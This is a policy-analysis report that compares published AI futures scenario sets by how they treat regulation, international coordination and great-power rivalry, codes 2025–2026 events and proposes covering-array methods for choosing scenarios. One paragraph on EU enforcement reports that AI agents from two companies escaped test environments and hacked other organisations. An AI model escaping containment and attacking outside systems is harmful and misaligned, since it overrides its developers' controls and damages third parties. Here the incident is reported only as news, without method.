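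In interviews by Pavel and colleagues, experts disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose and expected AGI to have much more mixed effects, which favours a finer division of outcomes. But they also said that cooperative approaches were unlikely to succeed if the United States and China distrusted each other. If they are right, many combinations of strong coordination and intense rivalry would be rare, and a separate variable for each would add little. The Corked Bottle is RAND's own example of how such a combination could still arise.

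The four teams' objections to separating governance are practical, and none argues that it is too unimportant to separate. CFG capped its narratives at ten to avoid overwhelming readers, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota limited themselves to three variables "for the sake of simplicity". As a compromise, CFG worked with nine parameters but introduced the scenarios through two, pace and centralisation. This makes the set easy to approach, but a reader who stops at those two won't learn that CFG treated the race and the agreement as separate questions.

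Cass-Beggs and da Mota handle complexity differently, by encouraging readers to vary the political and geopolitical context themselves. This keeps the published set short but leaves readers with difficult work. Someone who adds intense rivalry to Precarious Precipice also has to reconsider how fast AI improves, how many developers lead and whether the recommended cooperation is still possible. A national security department could do that in a workshop, but it is probably too much for a minister with an evening to read the report.

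More variables also require more judgements about which combinations are plausible. CFG concedes that these judgements are subjective, and it used internal debate and outside experts to challenge its own. Outside experts help only if they disagree with the team in useful ways. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to protect its independence, which may have left it with fewer people who knew how AI companies would respond to a treaty.

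The teams try to avoid false precision. CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to think through each possibility. It publishes estimates of training runs and research automation, but advises readers to compare trends across scenarios rather than rely on single figures. Barnett and Scher rate risks only as low, mid or high and describe their scenarios as illustrative.

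CFG's yes-or-no definitions are harder to defend here, because a binding treaty between only the United States and China would fall short of its 20-party threshold for an agreement and count as "no", even though those are the two countries whose race most concerns CFG. The treaties in both endings of AI 2027 begin as deals between those two governments. A precise threshold makes coding more consistent, but it can put an important agreement in the same category as no agreement. A third value for a deal between the leading powers would fix this but would create more combinations.

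Cass-Beggs and da Mota limit the number of scenarios by separating cases only when the main danger differs. If people can control superintelligence, the main danger depends on the number of actors, so Hypercompetition and Hyperpower are separate scenarios. Rogue ASI covers one or more uncontrollable superintelligences in a single scenario, because a system that nobody can control is an existential threat whoever built it. Scenario writers could likewise give rivalry and coordination separate branches only where the difference would change what a government should do.

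## The futures each way of dividing governance leaves out

Of the twelve published scenario sets detailed enough to compare, none has a separate variable for each of regulation, coordination and rivalry. Half merge coordination with rivalry, and only the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) clearly separates those two.

In the table, "detail" means a detail of the narrative, and a question mark means that another careful reader could well choose a different label. The table omits EY because it names no axes, and Deloitte because it set regulation aside at the start.

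| Publisher or authors | Year | Futures | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first edition | 2024 | 5 | Held fixed for the UK, detail elsewhere | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination |
| GO-Science, second edition | 2026 | 5 | Held fixed for the UK, detail elsewhere | Merged with rivalry? | Merged with coordination? |
| OECD, global governance | 2024 | 4 | Merged with coordination? | Merged with regulation? | Detail? |
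| Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD | 2026 | 4 | Detail | Absent | Absent from the scenarios |
| PwC | 2025 | 3 | Merged with both others | Merged with both others | Merged with both others |
| World Economic Forum, new economy | 2025 | 4 | Detail | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination |
| World Economic Forum, jobs | 2026 | 4 | Detail | Detail | Detail |
| AI 2027 | 2025 | 2 | Separated | Merged with rivalry? | Merged with coordination? |
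| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 5, each with two endings | Detail | Separated | Separated |
| Pavel and colleagues for RAND | 2025 | 8 | Detail | Detail? | Assumed, with its intensity a detail |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2025 | 5 | Mostly absent | Mostly absent | Detail |
| Barnett and Scher | 2025 | 4 | Separated? | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination |

### What would change the doubtful labels

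The Government Office for Science's cooperation axis is the hardest to code because the two editions define it differently. The 2024 axis runs from countries sharing resources, aligning their regulations and having fewer conflicts to countries withholding resources, diverging on regulation and having more conflicts. The web version, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, reduces this to "more cooperation on big issues" or "more conflict".

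In GO-Science's 2026 edition, great powers compete at both ends of the axis. At the high end, nations agree on shared standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. At the low end, rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict. "Merged" seems the best label for this axis because a higher score means both more agreement and less conflict, although someone could reasonably argue that rivalry is fixed at intense and only coordination varies. GO-Science could settle the matter by scoring the two separately, since it already reviews the evidence on international cooperation and on global conflict under separate headings.

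AI 2027 would separate coordination from rivalry if the American AI's secret role in China's coup counts as rivalry, since the treaty is in force at the time. RAND's set would treat coordination separately if the treaty in The Corked Bottle counts as a branch, because the otherwise similar Cold War 2 has no treaty. Barnett and Scher leave regulation unspecified in one of their four scenarios, so a strict reader might call regulation a detail rather than a branch. The classification of the OECD's governance matrix could change most, if its narratives distinguish one common rule from several matching national rules.

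### Where the scenarios fall

The twelve sets contain 53 futures. Fourteen have enough political detail to fit one of the eight combinations, and another 16 could fit either of two. The other 23, including all eight OECD futures and all five from the Canadian workshop, have too little political detail to classify.

The next table classifies AI 2027's endings by their politics in the period between the vote and the treaties, and CFG's Plateau by its Decentralised Mayhem ending. It counts each borderline future in both rows it could fit. Like the coding, the placements are an outside reader's interpretation.

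| | Regulation, coordination, rivalry | Clear cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong, strong, mild | Trust-Based Transformation (PwC), Off Switch and Halt (Barnett and Scher) | 1 |
| B | Strong, strong, intense | The Corked Bottle (RAND) | 3 |
| C | Strong, weak, mild | None | 4 |
| D | Strong, weak, intense | US National Project (Barnett and Scher), AI 2027's slowdown, Decentralised Mayhem (CFG) | 10 |
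| E | Weak, strong, mild | None | 2 |
| F | Weak, strong, intense | None | 2 |
| G | Weak, weak, mild | None | 3 |
| H | Weak, weak, intense | Turbulent Times (PwC), Light-Touch (Barnett and Scher), AI 2027's race, five GO-Science scenarios | 7 |

H is crowded, B has one clear case, and C, E, F and G have none.

Three of the five GO-Science scenarios in H come from the 2024 edition. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone can adapt powerful open-source systems, and blocs of countries come into conflict. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, states race to develop AI while companies use it to replace staff. In AI "Wild West", authoritarian states sell AI tools abroad and may be spying through them. The other two are from 2026. In Open Frontier, the world splits into American and Chinese spheres, with conflict in East Asia, and in Take-Off, an arms race becomes as tense as the Cold War.

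GO-Science's scenarios are grim partly because it deliberately left largely benign futures out of the 2024 edition, since officials needed problems to test their policies on. Without these scenarios, H would have three clear cases, the same as D.

In every clear case, an agreement between states comes with strong regulation at home, so rows E and F are empty. Rivalry is mild only where states have an agreement, so rows C and G are also empty.

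The line between D and H depends on whether state control of a company counts as regulation. It counts in the US National Project, because the central project can enforce safeguards against misuse, but not in Take-Off, where a public-private partnership controls access to the best American systems and neglects safety to stay ahead of China. A reader who counted any state control as regulation would move Take-Off to D.

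### Futures the axis has no place for

A future can be missing because no point on an axis describes it. If Britain, Japan and Brazil passed different strict AI laws but remained on good terms, their laws would belong at the low end of GO-Science's 2024 axis and their peaceful relations at the high end, and a score in the middle would describe neither.

Under the 2026 wording, a future in which competing powers keep common standards now fits at the high end of the scale, but one with mild rivalry no longer fits anywhere. GO-Science may well have intended this, since it chose the ends of the scale to mark plausible outcomes for 2030, and one of its key findings is that global competition will probably continue.

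Neither edition has an axis for regulation. When GO-Science had the research company Thinks discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public in 2023, GO-Science added regulations and laws to one of its five critical uncertainties, the one about ownership, access and constraints. It explains that participants couldn't otherwise have discussed regulation in that part of the exercise.

The merged axis also affects one of the 2024 edition's main recommendations. GO-Science calls international cooperation a "low regret" action because more of it would help in all five scenarios. It probably would, but high cooperation on this axis also includes aligned regulations and less conflict, so the scenarios can't show which of the three would help. A minister deciding how much to spend on negotiations and how much on a domestic regulator would want to know which it is.

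### Futures lost in selection

A set of scenarios can also leave out a future that its axes allow. In the 2026 edition, capability and cooperation both run from 1 to 5, so AI could surpass experts at nearly everything while nations agree on common standards. The only published scenario with a capability score of 5 is Take-Off, which scores 1 for cooperation.

GO-Science treats the missing combination as possible. It notes that highly capable systems could start an arms race but also "mobilise cooperation", presumably because they would frighten governments. The 2026 edition has six axes. Even using only the two extremes of each gives 64 combinations, so five scenarios had to leave most of them out.

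The method chapter of the 2024 edition doesn't list the 13 shortlisted combinations, so outsiders can't check which political futures the experts voted out and which ones GO-Science had already rejected as implausible.

Users of a framework also choose which of its scenarios to keep. GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 framework. The department assumed high AI capability and kept three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which score 5, 1 and 1 for cooperation. It also redefined the cooperation axis as whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards. This is sensible for a health service, since the supplier matters more to a hospital than diplomacy does. But the adapted set omits every future with a middling level of cooperation, and its cooperation axis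 no longer measures conflict between great powers.

### Futures that only the story shows

Some futures appear in the text of the scenarios but not in their scores. GO-Science charts six scores for each 2026 scenario, and a busy official may look only at the chart. The table compares the cooperation scores with the politics described in the stories.

| Scenario | Cooperation score | Relations between states | Control over AI developers and users |
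|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Competition continues, with more trade controls | Legal liability limits how much AI does alone |
| Open Frontier | 2 | American and Chinese spheres, with conflict in East Asia | Western rules have little hold over Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards, and compliance elsewhere is partial | The US government steers the leading companies without owning them |
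| Transformation Economy | 1 | Many countries depend on foreign AI | The US government steers the leading companies without owning them |
| Take-Off | 1 | An arms race as tense as the Cold War | A public-private partnership in the US, and nationalisation in China |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off have the same cooperation score but different politics. In Transformation Economy, Britain's problem is dependence on the United States, which a government could address with domestic computing power and better terms from suppliers. In Take-Off, the problem is the risk of war, and neither measure would help much with that.

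No score records how tightly the US government controls American developers. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe that control in almost the same words, but Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation and 3 for access to AI, while Transformation Economy scores 1 for both. Transformation Economy therefore has strict control by one government without common international rules, but someone searching the scores for that combination wouldn't find it.

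### The main missing futures

**Strict national rules without common ones.** The scenarios leave out the calm version of this future (C), in which the United States, the EU, Japan and China are on good terms but each licenses AI developers under a different law, and a system approved in one market has to pass new tests in the next. Transformation Economy and RAND's The New '90s come closest, but in both the United States dominates AI. The version with intense rivalry (D) has three clear cases, though in two of them the state takes control of a leading project, and no independent regulator supervises several companies.

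**In F, rival powers have an agreement but regulate their own developers lightly.** The United States and China might agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and to report serious accidents to each other, and both might keep their word. They would still compete everywhere else and put few legal duties on their companies. The World Economic Forum's Digitalized Order and GO-Science's Augmented Growth could fit F, but Augmented Growth is closer to B because the American government steers the leading developers.

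In a future with **low rivalry and little regulation**, AI is a large and profitable industry that governments treat much like other software. Companies set the pace, and nobody expects AI to decide a war. This future is E or G, depending on whether states agree on a few technical standards. No scenario is a clear case of it, although two in GO-Science's 2024 edition are borderline.

In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and countries become more willing to work together. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a company launches a system that it presents as artificial general intelligence. Governments have tried to collaborate on safety but disagree about how to achieve it, and the power of the big technology companies gets in the way. The story contains little about a race between countries.

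In the 2026 edition, GO-Science turned Knife Edge into Take-Off and lowered its cooperation score from 2 to 1 to reflect the AI race as a key theme. The change is a fair response to three years of events, but it removed one of the few futures in any set where AI becomes very powerful without an arms race. The 2024 edition also lists a "wildcard", a radical outcome for testing plans, in which technology companies influence world events at least as effectively as states. This is also close to G, but it is three sentences long and not part of any scenario.

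### Two policies that pass and then fail

The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but a real one will probably work only in some. If a set of scenarios leaves out the futures in which a strategy would fail, that strategy can look ideal.

Suppose a government has an emergency team that protects hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks. It plans to cut the team once the United States and China sign an agreement on AI. A finance ministry might like this plan because the signing would set a clear date for the savings.

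The plan works in all four of Barnett and Scher's scenarios. In Light-Touch, the US National Project and Threat of Sabotage, the two powers don't sign such an agreement, so the team stays. In the fourth, Off Switch and Halt, they sign one and it stops dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse in that scenario as low, so a smaller team would probably be enough for the government.

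The plan fails in F, where the two powers sign an agreement on nuclear command and accident reports and the government cuts its team. Companies in both countries can still release systems with few safeguards, so the risk of misuse is probably closer to the high rating that Barnett and Scher give Light-Touch. The government took the treaty as evidence that developers faced limits. That inference holds in the four published scenarios, where the only agreement comes with such limits. A safer plan would keep the team until there are binding rules on developers or a lasting fall in attacks.

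The gap at C causes a different mistake. Suppose the UK sets up a national testing centre that checks British AI products against the safety standards its allies favour. Every exporter must pay for the test and gets a single certificate to show foreign buyers.

An official who tests this policy against GO-Science's 2026 edition would probably approve it. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) share safety standards for the most capable systems, so one certificate could open many markets. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, doubts about reliability or security put off some buyers, and a certificate might reassure them. A certificate would help less in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate the market, and in Take-Off, where regulation has hardly slowed adoption, so the fee would be a modest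 waste in those two scenarios.

Now suppose the EU demands records of training data, the United States demands tests against hacking, and Japan demands a named person who is legally liable. The three are on friendly terms, but no single certificate satisfies all their laws. A small British company pays for the national test and three more, so the centre has made exporting more expensive.

The official missed this because effective safety standards in GO-Science's five scenarios come either from allies acting together or from the developers' own technical work. None of the scenarios has friendly countries imposing strict and incompatible tests. A centre that could certify products under several foreign laws would do much better in C, but it would cost more, and the extra spending would look wasteful in all five published scenarios.

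Readers of the 2024 edition might have considered a clash of strict national laws, since countries at the low end of its cooperation axis take their regulations in different directions. The 2026 axis no longer mentions this. Officials can still cover the gap, because GO-Science advises them to test plans against unexpected shocks as well as scenarios. One of its example shocks is universal support for industry safety standards. A clash of strict national laws would work just as well, but officials would have to add it themselves.

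### Published reviews

No published review appears to classify AI scenario sets by regulation, coordination and rivalry, so these labels can't be checked directly against one. A few works are similar enough to compare with them.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, classifies the dimensions along which AI governance could develop, which supports the premise that governance is more than one variable. But the chapter draws these dimensions from AI policy and debate, so it doesn't test how GO-Science or anyone else built their axes.

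*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want faster development and scholars who focus on present harms. It sorts these texts by belief, for example by what each group thinks is wrong with society now. The scenarios in AI 2027 and those in Barnett and Scher would presumably both belong to the first group, and the two sets get nearly the same labels in the table above. Perhaps a shared outlook leads to a similar design, but two sets are too few to tell.

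The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) included a short review of earlier scenario work in its study. CFG credits Shell's 2025 energy scenarios with showing how geopolitics and supply bottlenecks can speed up or hold back technology adoption. It also distinguishes scenario sets with several branches from Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI, which follows a single path. The review gathers lessons for CFG's own method and doesn't cover whether other teams merged their political variables.

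Barnett and Scher name *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Martin and colleagues, as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own. It compares strategies, which usually combine a domestic policy with a foreign one, so it is likely to merge the same variables that strategy-based scenarios do.

The clearest disagreement is over where governance belongs. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) proposes a "dual approach" of writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the contexts it might operate in, then connecting the two. On that view, Hobbs and colleagues were right to leave politics out of their scenarios, and their rows of the table have gaps because the context scenarios are still missing. The approach would stop authors from tying fast AI progress to an arms race by default, but they could still merge regulation, coordination and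 rivalry in the context scenarios.

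## Whether the three variables move together, and what separating them costs

Teams that merge coordination and rivalry into one axis can argue that the two move together in practice, so the merged axis leaves out only unlikely futures. Or they can admit that it leaves out plausible futures, but argue that a scenario set with more variables would be too hard to write and use.

### How closely the variables would have to move together

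A government that fears losing a race has a reason not to slow its own developers. Donald Trump said when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivalry also makes agreements harder to reach, since a limit that only one side keeps gives the other a lead. Without common limits, strict national laws do more harm to the countries that pass them, because their developers can move abroad or lose customers to competitors in laxer countries.

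If these effects are strong, most plausible futures are close to A, where states share strict rules and hardly race, or H, where they race with few rules. A single axis from A to H would then lose little information.

The opposing argument is that danger can bring rivals to agree. Two hostile powers have the most to gain from a hotline, because they are the ones who might start a war by mistake. Both also benefit from keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. As AI becomes more dangerous, such agreements become more valuable, even if the two sides trust each other no more than before. RAND's scenario The Corked Bottle relies on this argument when a frightening accident leads two rivals to sign a treaty.

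Both arguments could be right. Rivalry might prevent any deal on how fast to develop AI, while danger leads rivals to make narrower deals on accidents or weapons. A scenario team mainly needs to know how often the variables move separately, and even a strong link between them may leave many exceptions.

As an invented example, suppose the world's political climate is either good or bad, and each of the three variables independently follows it nine times out of ten. Any two of them will then fit the expected pattern 82% of the time, but all three will fit it only 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of futures fall outside A and H. If each variable follows the climate eight times out of ten, nearly half do. The variables therefore have to be more closely linked than the agreement between pairs suggests before a single axis can safely replace all three.

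### Ten events, coded

The next table gives codes for ten events from 2025 and 2026. A dash means no clear change. As with the scenario sets, the codes are this report's interpretation.

| Date | Event | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose AI models begin, with a year's grace before enforcement | Slightly up in the EU | – | – |
| January 2026 | The US eases its licence policy for some chip exports to China | – | – | Slightly down |
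| July 2026 | China's rules on human-like AI services take effect | Up in China | – | – |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems | Down in the EU | – | – |
| August 2026 | The EU gains power to enforce its duties on general-purpose models | Up in the EU | – | – |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | – | Slightly up | – |
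| September 2026 | Six American companies sign a voluntary White House accord | – | – | – |
| 16 November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres | – | – | Up |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | – | Slightly up | – |
| 2 December 2026 | An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images begins to apply | Up in the EU | – | – |

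No event changes more than one variable, partly because, by definition, a law counts as regulation and an export control counts as rivalry. A fairer test is whether the variables moved in the expected directions over the same months.

### Regulation went several ways at once

The EU tightened and loosened its AI rules in the same summer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

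But on 27 July, six days before the new powers took effect, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The same law added the ban on sexual images. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

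The EU needed no agreement with Washington or Beijing for any of this, and enforcement could damage relations with an ally. The Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though officially it has only requested information. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents broke out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. The probes could raise tensions with the United States, according to Bloomberg, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In PwC's scenarios, by contrast, stronger regulation comes with better international cooperation.

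The United States fits the causal argument much better. It combines intense rivalry with very little binding federal regulation, and Trump connects the two. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the country was the world leader in AI and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

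The White House accord doesn't change the coding. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so it places no legal duty on the six companies, and it isn't coordination between states because no other government signed it.

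China is in the same race but has imposed new rules on its companies. Before the rules on human-like AI services took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised agents that imitate people, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). So intense rivalry doesn't rule out regulation. But these rules apply to consumer services and probably do little to slow the development of more capable models. The Chinese case is therefore consistent with the view that rivalry prevents only rules that would make a country lose its lead.

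At the end of 2026, the United States therefore belongs in H, and the EU belongs in D, which combines strong regulation with weak coordination and intense rivalry. A single worldwide value for regulation would be wrong for one of them.

### An agreement and a chip rule in the same week

The evidence on coordination and rivalry comes mainly from relations between the United States and China. In 2025, American officials refused by default to license exports of certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review in January. The change slightly reduced rivalry without any agreement about AI.

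In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

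On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The law firm Katten summarises the rule in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers customers who train models on such a company's behalf.

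Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. The Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the agreement. In the same interview, he defended the chip restrictions and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

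Coordination and rivalry thus rose in the same week. The Treasury was involved in both, since Katten reports that it and the National Security Council directed the writing of the chip rule. This makes it hard to explain the combination as two agencies pursuing conflicting policies. Bessent had said a week earlier that the two countries would have to reconcile competition with responsibility. An axis on which more coordination means less rivalry cannot represent a government that deliberately increases both.

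### What a defender of the merged axis could reply

A defender of the merged axis could point out that the November agreement came during a thaw. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting, the two leaders' third that year. Earlier meetings had produced a framework for cutting tariffs and extended a trade truce. If rivalry means general hostility, it fell while coordination rose, which fits a merged axis. The agreement is an exception only if rivalry means competition over AI. That meaning is more useful to a company that wants to buy chips, but the general one may be better for a foreign ministry.

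The increase in coordination was also small. A dialogue, an alert channel and a promise about military decisions don't limit anyone's development of AI, and Bessent described no way to check that either side keeps the promise. Under CFG's definition, which requires a binding framework with at least 20 parties, there was no agreement at the start or end of 2026. If each variable can take only two values, coordination counts as weak and rivalry as intense for the whole year.

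It is also unclear whether danger brought the two governments together. The September agreement followed the summer's hacking incidents and weeks of calls for stricter regulation, so the timing fits the argument that a shared scare can lead to cooperation. But the leaders were meeting anyway, and they may have wanted something to announce. A consultant at the Shenzhen summit told The Straits Times that both sides might prefer to start with relatively easy subjects such as farm trade. Promising to talk about AI could be similarly easy.

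The two years refute the claim that coordination and rivalry over AI always move in opposite directions, but can't refute the claim that they usually do. If the expected pattern broke in only one year out of five, two years would still include at least one exception 36% of the time. The events also aren't independent. Most of the evidence on coordination involves the same two presidents, and a quarrel between them could lead to the end of the dialogue and tighter chip rules on the same day.

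### From 64 combinations to 256

The second defence of merging is that it saves work. In its 2026 edition, GO-Science frames global cooperation as two questions: how far nations will cooperate on AI, and whether competition and militarisation will make conflict worse. Giving each question its own axis, and adding one for regulation outside the UK, would raise the total from six axes to eight. With two poles per axis, the possible combinations would rise from 64 to 256. Five scenarios cover about 8% of 64 combinations, but just under 2% of 256.

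Going from six axes to eight would add less work than these figures suggest. GO-Science checks each pole against the poles of every other axis, which takes 60 checks for six axes and 112 for eight, so the checking nearly doubles while the number of combinations quadruples. It would be harder to choose five scenarios from a much longer list of plausible combinations, and to explain eight scores to readers who may already find six too many.

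Even six axes produce too many combinations to cover, so a more realistic standard is that every pair of conditions appears together in at least one scenario. The exercise can then reveal policies that fail when two particular conditions coincide.

### Showing every pair in a few scenarios

Software testers have the same difficulty. A program with eight on-off settings has 256 configurations, and testing them all may take too long. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes a design, the covering array, that needs far fewer tests. Each row is a test and each column is a setting. In the pairwise version, any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The survey cites evidence that most software errors result from interactions among a few settings, so testing pairs can find many of them.

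In a scenario set, each row would be a scenario and each column a variable. For regulation, coordination and rivalry, four rows are enough.

| | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Strong | Mild |
| D | Strong | Weak | Intense |
| F | Weak | Strong | Intense |
| G | Weak | Weak | Mild |

The next table checks the design by taking two columns at a time and listing the pair of values in each row.

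| Columns | A | D | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and coordination | Strong, strong | Strong, weak | Weak, strong | Weak, weak |
| Regulation and rivalry | Strong, mild | Strong, intense | Weak, intense | Weak, mild |
| Coordination and rivalry | Strong, mild | Weak, intense | Strong, intense | Weak, mild |

Each line has four different pairs, so all twelve possible pairings appear once each. The only other group of four that works is B, C, E and H. With either group, a team would have to write two kinds of future that have no clear case in the published sets.

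The UK testing centre shows how the design can help. It fails in C, where friendly countries have strict but incompatible laws. C isn't in the first group, but D is, and D also combines strict national laws with weak common rules. An official who tried the policy in D would probably notice that one certificate can't satisfy several foreign laws, even though the countries in D are less friendly.

The design leaves out H, which combines weak regulation, weak coordination and intense rivalry, so it can miss a failure that needs all three. G, F and D each have only two of those conditions. A team that worries about an unregulated race, as most do, could add H as a fifth scenario.

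### Why eight variables need only six scenarios

The number of scenarios needed to cover every pairing of values for any two variables grows slowly as variables are added. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give the largest number of two-valued variables that m rows can cover in this way, where each row is a scenario. It is the number of ways to choose m/2 − 1 items from m − 1, with m/2 rounded down if m is odd.

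| Scenarios | Most variables whose pairings they can all show |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |

The design explains the jump from four variables to ten. In the first of six scenarios, every variable takes its high value. Each variable is also high in exactly two of the other five scenarios, and no two variables share the same pair. There are ten ways to pick two scenarios out of five, so there is room for ten variables.

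For any two variables, the five scenarios cover all four combinations of high and low. Both variables are high in the first scenario. They are high in different pairs of the remaining scenarios, so at least one scenario has only the first variable high and at least one has only the second high. No more than four of the five scenarios have either variable high, so both are low in at least one. "High" and "low" are interchangeable labels, so a team can use any combination of the three variables as its first scenario.

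Showing every combination of any two axes would take six scenarios with GO-Science's present six axes, one more than it published. Separating coordination from rivalry and adding regulation would make eight axes, which would still take six scenarios. Showing every combination of any three of the eight would take 12, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

### Where the method breaks down

Covering arrays are built on the assumption that any two values can occur together, which scenario teams don't assume, and ruling out a pairing can increase the number of scenarios needed. Suppose a team decides that strong coordination never occurs with weak regulation, because states write their agreements into domestic law. That removes E and F. Strong coordination then occurs only in A and B, and weak regulation only in G and H. The team needs all four to show each of these values with both mild and intense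 rivalry. It also needs C or D to pair strong regulation with weak coordination, which raises the minimum from four scenarios to five.

Finer scales also raise the number of scenarios. If coordination could be weak, moderate or strong, and rivalry had three levels too, covering every combination of those two variables alone would take nine scenarios. A team that wanted to distinguish a US–China deal from a worldwide treaty by adding a level would have to write several more scenarios.

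A set of conditions can also pass every pairwise check and still make an unconvincing scenario. A software test can be useful even if no user would ever think of it, but officials have to believe a scenario long enough to plan for it. For example, if rivals who barely regulate their companies sign an agreement and keep it, the scenario needs to include a plausible reason. If the reason is weak, readers will ignore the scenario and won't consider the pairings it was meant to show.

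Some selection methods handle plausibility better. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) start from a morphological analysis, keep only the plausible combinations, and look for the most varied small set among them. They turned the method into software and used it in work on food security and environmental change. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* proposes another way to maximise variety, and warns against sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual. The clustering of AI scenarios around H suggests that they tend to be far from business as usual, although a continuing race may by now be business as usual.

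Scenarios can be chosen to show where a proposed policy would fail, as well as for variety. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two aims. This suits a department with a particular plan, such as cutting its emergency team after a US–China agreement. That department needs F, where the agreement leaves developers largely free, more than it needs an even spread of futures. GO-Science can't choose this way for everyone, because it writes for departments whose plans it doesn't know.

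### How many scenarios readers can use

*Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* recommends using a relatively small number of scenarios because people usually find it difficult to compare many qualitatively different ones. It cites works from 2001 and 2005 for this. The advice is a reason not to publish 12 scenarios to show every combination of three variables, but it doesn't establish that six are harder to use than five.

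Published practice gives only a rough idea of how many scenarios are useful. The twelve AI sets contain two to eight scenarios each, or up to ten if CFG's alternative endings are counted separately. Those are the numbers authors were willing to write, and readers may use fewer. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, kept only three of GO-Science's five when it adapted them. A direct test would be to give similar teams sets of four, six and eight scenarios, ask them to improve the same policy, and compare how many weaknesses they find. This would cost little compared with a national foresight project.

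Reading time may also matter less than the number of differences readers must remember. Six scenarios that each vary eight conditions may be more tiring than eight that each vary three. If so, the objection to extra variables holds even when a covering array keeps the number of scenarios down.

### Separate scores and user-made variations

The easiest remedy is to leave the scenarios as they are and score them on more variables. GO-Science could replace its single cooperation score with separate scores for coordination and rivalry, and add one for foreign governments' control over developers. The stories already contain the information needed to score these. Transformation Economy and Take-Off would still both score low on coordination, but they would score differently on rivalry.

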